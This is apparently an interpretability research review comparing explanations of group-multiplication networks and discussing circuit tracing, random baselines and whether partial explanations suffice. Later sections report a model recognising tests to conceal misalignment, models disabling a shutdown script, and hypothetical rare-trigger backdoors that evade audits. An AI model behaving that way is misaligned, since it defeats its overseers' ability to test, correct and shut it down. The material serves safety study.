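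$$f(z \mid x, y) = w(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,\big]$$

Each neuron $i$ adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second. If the sum is positive, the neuron raises or lowers the candidates' scores in proportion to the sum.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks in terms of matrices. A *representation* $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. According to their account, the network

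1. looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$;
2. multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$;
3. multiplies the result by $\rho(z^{-1})$, the matrix that undoes candidate $z$, and uses the sum of the diagonal entries (the *trace*) as the score.

The correct candidate $z$ equals $xy$, so multiplying $\rho(xy)$ by $\rho(z^{-1})$ gives the identity matrix, and no permutation's matrix has a larger trace. Two representations mattered in the network they studied most closely: the "sign" representation, which maps each permutation to +1 or −1, and the "standard" representation, which maps each permutation to a 4 × 4 matrix.

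Chughtai and colleagues supported this account with four kinds of evidence:

- **Scores.** The two representations' traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the test loss by 70%.
- **Input and output weights.** The entries of the two matrices accounted for practically all the variance in the input weights and 94% of the variance in the output weights.
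- **Hidden layer.** Of the 128 neurons, 119 dealt only with the standard representation and seven only with the sign, while two were always off. The researchers could read $\rho(xy)$ from the activations almost without error.
- **Ablation.** Removing the standard representation's $\rho(xy)$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ from the same layer did no harm.

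Similar evidence appeared in two kinds of network trained on seven groups. The explanation had therefore passed the usual checks for a circuit, because the named components were enough to perform the task and the network failed without them.

But none of this evidence showed how the network performed the second step. $\rho(xy)$ can be read from the hidden layer, so the product is available there, but the network may have computed it without multiplying two matrices. In the standard neurons, $\rho(xy)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance, slightly less than the 12.1% that the explanation didn't cover. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unexplained part was a side effect of multiplying with ReLU, and showed that removing this part did no harm.

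### The same networks explained by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on $S_5$ and on the permutations of six objects. Their plots showed that each neuron's input to the ReLU took only a few distinct values. The matrix account gave no reason to expect this.

The values corresponded to *cosets*, which are equal-sized classes of permutations that share some property, such as moving the object in place 5 to place 2. Suppose a neuron's job is to detect whether two permutations together move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first moves the object from place 5 to some place $j$. The second brings an object to place 1 from some place $k$. The combination does what the neuron is looking for only if $j = k$. One of Stander and colleagues' examples uses these values:

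| Place $j$ or $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation adds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second permutation adds | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If $j$ and $k$ are equal, the two numbers cancel and the neuron stays off. If $j = 4$ and $k = 2$, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves an object from place 5 to place 1. If $j = 2$ and $k = 4$, the sum is −4, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the permutation.

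Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits this one. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 is the number of objects that $z$ and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. A network that rules out wrong placements would also give higher scores to candidates that share more placements with the right answer, so its scores would follow the trace without any matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues also proved that functions that are constant on cosets tend to be concentrated in a few representations, the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had found in the weights. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it just means multiplying +1s and −1s.

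They supported their own coset account with ablations and interventions. In 126 of 128 networks trained on $S_5$, removing every neuron that didn't follow cosets had no effect on accuracy. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, so that a neuron would fire whether its sum was positive or negative, reduced the loss, as the account predicts.

### A control for the coset experiments

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks could not be using cosets because 53 is prime, which means the group can be divided into cosets only trivially, with each number in its own coset or all of them in one.

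| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every intervention changed performance in the same direction in both kinds of network. This included the surprising improvement from the absolute value, which reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing these tests was weak evidence for it because networks that work differently also pass them.

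This doesn't show that the account was wrong about $S_5$, because the histograms and ablations are separate evidence. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the neurons follow cosets and that the weights consist of entries from a representation's matrices. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

### One account that covers both

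Wu and colleagues found the missing structure by asking *which* combination of matrix entries each neuron used. For the standard representation, it involves five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each permutation's matrix moves these points onto one another, just as the permutation rearranges the five objects. (With four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) Each neuron uses two of the points, $b$ and $b'$, and a direction $a$ that all the neurons share:

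$$l(x) = b^\top \rho(x)\, a, \qquad r(y) = -a^\top \rho(y)\, b', \qquad u(z) = -b^\top \rho(z)\, b'$$

The weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Each input weight also depends only on where the permutation or its inverse sends one point, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found.

The full set has 25 neurons, one for each pair of points. Changing the input only reshuffles the pairs, so the right answer always leads by the same margin. This property depends on how the neurons combine, so studying them one at a time would not reveal it.

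The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are also 4 × 4. The other representation needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one. The difference had been puzzling because Chughtai and colleagues had expected matrix size to determine which representations a network learns.

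### What each account could prove

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into compact proofs of accuracy, using the approach of Gross and colleagues. Each proof constructs an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealized network, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than this maximum difference.

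They trained 100 networks on $S_5$.

| Basis of the proof | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| Sets of points | 50.4% |
| Sets of points, only in the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% |

The proof based on sets of points took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The table has no row for the matrix account because Wu and colleagues didn't build a separate proof for it. That account treats the multiplication as a black box, so it contains no information about what the ReLUs do that a proof could use.

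The 0% for cosets shows that the coset account was too incomplete for this kind of proof. It doesn't refute the account, whose main observation was true of every network Wu and colleagues examined. The account doesn't specify which values a neuron gives to different cosets or how its output weights vary among the answers it favors, and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

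Proofs were more useful for finding the limits of the new explanation. They guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a guarantee and found that many lacked a shared direction $a$ or some pairs of points. All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties would not have distinguished the two groups.

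Different evidence exposed the gaps at each stage. The first account had passed ablations and predicted the scores, but it didn't predict the distinct values that Stander and colleagues saw in single neurons. The second, the coset account, had also passed interventions, but a control on another group showed that those interventions proved little. When Wu and colleagues then tried to write a proof, they had to specify everything that the coset account had left open.

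### Circuit tracing on a partly known mechanism

Language models rarely allow such clean comparisons. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders would find a known mechanism. It chose the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, for which other researchers had found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

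Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active at a time, and used it to trace the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The resulting graph correctly showed information flowing from the "11" to the end of the prompt, where the most influential features favored later years. The researchers found these features without the laborious experiments of the original study.

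The features did not reproduce the comparison as cleanly as the neurons had:

- The highest-ranked feature for the answer "18" favored large numbers, especially those above 60, but hardly depended on the starting year. It would promote 62 even for a war that began in 90.
- One feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. Goodfire's researchers say that the narrowest ones look like special-case lookups.
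- A fairly influential feature favored *small* numbers, contrary to the task.
- Others had no obvious counterpart in the earlier account. One promoted even numbers after an odd starting year and was also active before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

Narrow features could mean that the transcoder memorized cases that the model handles by a general rule, as in Olah's toy model. They could also come from the choice of prompt, because Goodfire selected features by their influence on one sentence about 1711, whereas the neuron study combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also calculated each feature's effect on the answer in isolation, and for several features this effect didn't match the texts that activated it most.

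The reference mechanism isn't certain either. Goodfire calls it only partially reverse-engineered, and the published Greater-Than circuit failed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. An unexpected feature, such as the one for even numbers, could therefore be a transcoder error or a real part of the mechanism that the earlier study missed. Interventions on GPT-2 might have helped to tell which, but Goodfire doesn't report any. The replication shows that circuit tracing can find relevant parts of a mechanism, but not how often the method is right.

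### Networks with random weights

Even when nobody knows a network's true mechanism, researchers can check a test by applying it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score can't be evidence of a learned mechanism.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

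- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings kept;
- a control in which every token got a new random embedding each time it appeared.

A language model wrote a description of what activated each feature in a sample of 100 from each autoencoder. It then received texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to predict whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. This is a common automated check of whether features have a describable meaning.

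In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores, while features from the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also often similar. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

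A likely explanation is that random networks preserve information about individual words. Suppose an activation combines a few word features, so that $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are close to zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a combination of the same few features in new directions. An autoencoder can still find them, and a feature that is active only on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make activations sparser, and they don't claim to know which effect matters more.

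They did find a measure that separated the two kinds of network. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity across different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract, while in random models it stayed lower. But entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness, since a feature that responded equally to eight unrelated words would also have 3 bits.

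One possible reply is that the descriptions of the random networks' features may be correct. A random network passes on information about words, and an autoencoder that finds word features has described this accurately. Heap and colleagues accept this point. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect learned computation, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained networks. There is also contrary evidence from chess, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, unlike the meanings of words, needn't be sparse in the input. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) revisits whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

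### Interpretations as statistical claims

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomized networks as a baseline. This approach treats an interpretation as a statistical claim, whose score must be higher than one would expect if the network had not learned the proposed mechanism. Suppose a researcher applies the whole procedure, including any search for features or circuits, to the trained network and 99 randomized ones. If all 100 scores came from the same distribution, the trained network would have only a 1% chance of ranking first. Shi and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared a circuit's edges with irrelevant ones.

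The result depends on which network serves as the control. Autoencoders trained on Pythia easily beat those trained on a control with a new random embedding for every token, but most of their advantage disappeared when the control was a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear alignment maps would also fail the comparison with random weights, since they reached 100% IIA on untrained language models.

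A higher score on a trained network than on a random one shows only that the score reflects something learned. The coset interventions would probably have passed this comparison, because a network with random weights can't multiply permutations. Their weakness appeared only when Wu and colleagues used a network that had learned a different algorithm. For a claim about *how* a network performs a task, a trained network with another known mechanism is a much more informative control.

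## Whether a partial explanation is enough

The coset account correctly described the group networks' neurons but was too vague to prove anything about the networks' accuracy. An incomplete account like this can be enough for one purpose but not for another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that someone who wants to make crude changes to a model may accept a different level of detail from someone who wants to guarantee its performance.

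### Showing that a mechanism exists

A partial account can be enough to show that a mechanism exists and matters. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got them all right. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to features that detect harm and features linked to refusal, which together keep certain attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

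This is good evidence that the refusal feature causes many of the errors, even if most of the model remains unexplained. It doesn't show that the feature is the only cause, since nine answers were still wrong.

A claim that a mechanism exists still has to explain the evidence better than the alternatives do. Goel and colleagues tested several alternatives, including that the model really believes the wrong answer in a harmful context. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives, because many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

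*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) calls its case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku "existence proofs". In one, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It works out "Texas" and then "Austin", but it also uses a shortcut in parallel. The two-step explanation is therefore true as a partial account but would be false if presented as the whole mechanism.

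### Showing that nothing else is at work

Some uses of interpretability require a complete explanation. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the field has traditionally hoped to reverse-engineer a model so fully that researchers can be sure it contains no deception. A partial explanation can't support this conclusion, because the part it omits might be the deception.

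Mechanisms that act only on rare inputs are the hardest case. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which happens once in a million prompts. A researcher who tests an explanation on 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase, so an explanation that omits this behavior could get a perfect score on every test that uses those prompts. Common failures can also go unnoticed, as with the GPT-2 errors that the IOI circuit doesn't reproduce.

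Failing to find a mechanism doesn't show that it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, but they found features for the planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or their transcoder may have missed the features.

### Putting a limit on the remainder

A researcher might not need to explain everything if the unexplained part can't do much. Let $m_M(x)$ be the margin by which the model prefers a safe answer on input $x$, and let $m_C(x)$ be the margin that the explained part produces alone. Suppose that for every input in some set,

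$$|m_M(x) - m_C(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad m_C(x) > \delta$$

Then $m_M(x)$ is always positive, so the model gives the safe answer on every input in the set, whatever the remainder contains. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind are open to this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They think networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and they accept strategies that ignore the heuristics or bound their effect.

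The argument is sound, but the limit has to hold for every input, and researchers have proved worst-case limits of this kind only for small networks.

Average damage is much easier to measure, but it doesn't show how the damage is distributed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, the average increase would be 0.058 nats. That could be a slight increase on every token, or it could fall entirely on one token in a hundred, adding 5.8 nats to the loss on each of those tokens and making the right token about 330 times less likely.

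A limit on how much the unexplained remainder affects the outputs can miss a backup, even when that limit is zero. In the max(A, B) network, $\delta$ is zero for an explanation that includes only A, but B would keep the behavior going if someone removed A. Such a limit can therefore replace a full explanation for predicting outputs, but not for predicting what happens after the network is altered.

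### About a quarter of the prompts

Current explanations of large models are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that circuit tracing gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was difficult to quantify.

The figure reflects the researchers' own judgment of what counts as satisfying, on prompts they chose, not the share of the model's computation that they understood. They write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. The diagrams are subjective simplifications of graphs that come from an imperfect replacement model. Even before this simplification, the graphs' replacement and completeness scores are below 1.

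A method that succeeds on one in four cases is quite useful for showing that a mechanism exists, because researchers can choose the cases that work and check them with interventions. But it provides almost no evidence that a mechanism is absent, since a hidden mechanism could be active in the other three quarters of cases or go unnoticed even where the method succeeds.

### The case against aiming for everything

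Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team had given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. They now measure progress by *proxy tasks*, concrete problems on current models that stand in for problems the team expects with more advanced AI.

People who think a partial explanation is enough favor an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

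The team's work on sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve measures such as loss recovered, but nobody could say how a given error affected the features' usefulness. Testing the features on tasks was more informative. Classifiers built from them mostly generalized no better than simpler ones, but the features were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

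Nanda and colleagues also doubt that the larger goal can be reached. Dictionary methods leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and backup components obscure the results of ablations. Models also now reason at length and use tools, which makes their behavior harder to trace. In Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

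One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, so demanding early practical results could steer researchers away from the most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues concede that this may be true and want some researchers to keep doing open-ended science. But they think the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it, and they would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks.

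Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to mainly aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms, which has proven difficult. It now favors work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is working on monitors for misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words, on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, and on the basic science of how models think and generalize.

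Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This weakens one argument for simple methods, since Nanda and colleagues recommend reading the written reasoning first. Lindsey proposes inspecting activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. An alarm can prompt an investigation, but a model that triggers no alarm may still be unsafe.

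### The case for keeping the larger goal

Many researchers still want the full explanation. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time. It classifies this work as targeting the worst case, where claims that something is absent from a network matter most.

Goodfire's researchers argue that the task is easier than people thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata contends that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

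Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

If these results hold up, researchers can study the network's own neurons without a replacement model and its approximation errors, which would answer one of Google DeepMind's complaints. Backup components and long chains of reasoning would still be problems, as would explaining how neurons combine, which the first two accounts of the group networks left open. Tigges and colleagues trace the circuits around each neuron, but they also report that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

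The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replied that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used. It asks for tests on gibberish, on odd tokens that make models malfunction, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This is a fair request if the goal is to rule out hidden mechanisms, because a neuron that reacts to a rare trigger might look idle, or seem to have a single harmless function, on ordinary text.

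### What success on a task can show

Researchers can't easily talk themselves into believing they succeeded at a task, but their success may not come from understanding the model. In one study that Nanda and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other teams tried to discover it. Some of the data available to the teams was obviously suspicious, so parts of the solution amounted to a clever text search. Finding the goal didn't show that the teams understood how the model pursued it.

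Natural language autoencoders raise the same problem, because their descriptions are useful even though training doesn't explicitly reward them for being true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the autoencoders to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. A critical post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that researchers who judge methods by performance will keep whatever beats the benchmark, whether or not it produces understanding.

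Failure on a practical task is just as ambiguous. A classifier built from a sparse autoencoder's features can perform worse than a method trained for classification, even when the features describe the model correctly.

Researchers learn more about an explanation from tasks that test one of its predictions. A team at Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They suspected from the model's written reasoning that it was confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. They predicted that a clearer instruction would fix this, and the model always complied when given one. However, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the same instruction. Confusion explained Gemini's behavior in this test, but other models may resist for other reasons.

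Planted mechanisms can also help show that a mechanism is probably absent, though they can't prove it. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and auditors find 90% of such goals and never raise a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1.1%. This calculation assumes that goals that arise on their own are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody can check without finding some that arose on their own.

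### Accuracy, simplicity and scope

Usefulness on a task is only one reason to prefer an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect others from the philosophy of science, which they call explanatory virtues, and give most of them a formula. For an explanation $E$:

- **Accuracy** is the probability that $E$ gives to the data it was built on.
- **Fruitfulness** is the probability it gives to new data. Usefulness on a task is a special case.
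- **Simplicity** can mean few entities, a short description or a short program that generates the explanation.
- **Unification**, or scope, measures how well $E$ accounts for observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each one separately.

For instance, if an explanation implies that two fair coin flips always match, the probability of two heads is 1/2. It would be 1/4 if the flips were independent, so the connection provides one bit of information.

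Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations poorly on unification because researchers usually study one task at a time. Explanations of induction heads do better, since the same heads help with many tasks. An account of what such a head does everywhere could be preferable to a slightly more accurate account of its role in one task. But their framework has no fixed rule for weighing explanatory virtues such as unification and accuracy against each other. They recommend looking for explanations that can't gain accuracy without losing simplicity, and acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity is still an open question.

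They do combine the two in one criterion. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would increase

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ is its complexity. Measured in bits, this is the two-part code from the section on description length with the sign reversed.

This criterion can favor leaving out the very detail that makes an absence claim false. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the rule that the model writes insecure code after a phrase found in one prompt in a million. In a sample of 100,000 prompts without the phrase, adding the rule barely improves accuracy, so the rule fails the criterion. In a billion prompts, the phrase would appear about 1,000 times. An explanation without the rule that gave the insecure code a one-in-a-million chance each time would need about 20 bits per case, or 20,000 bits in all, so the rule would easily meet the criterion.
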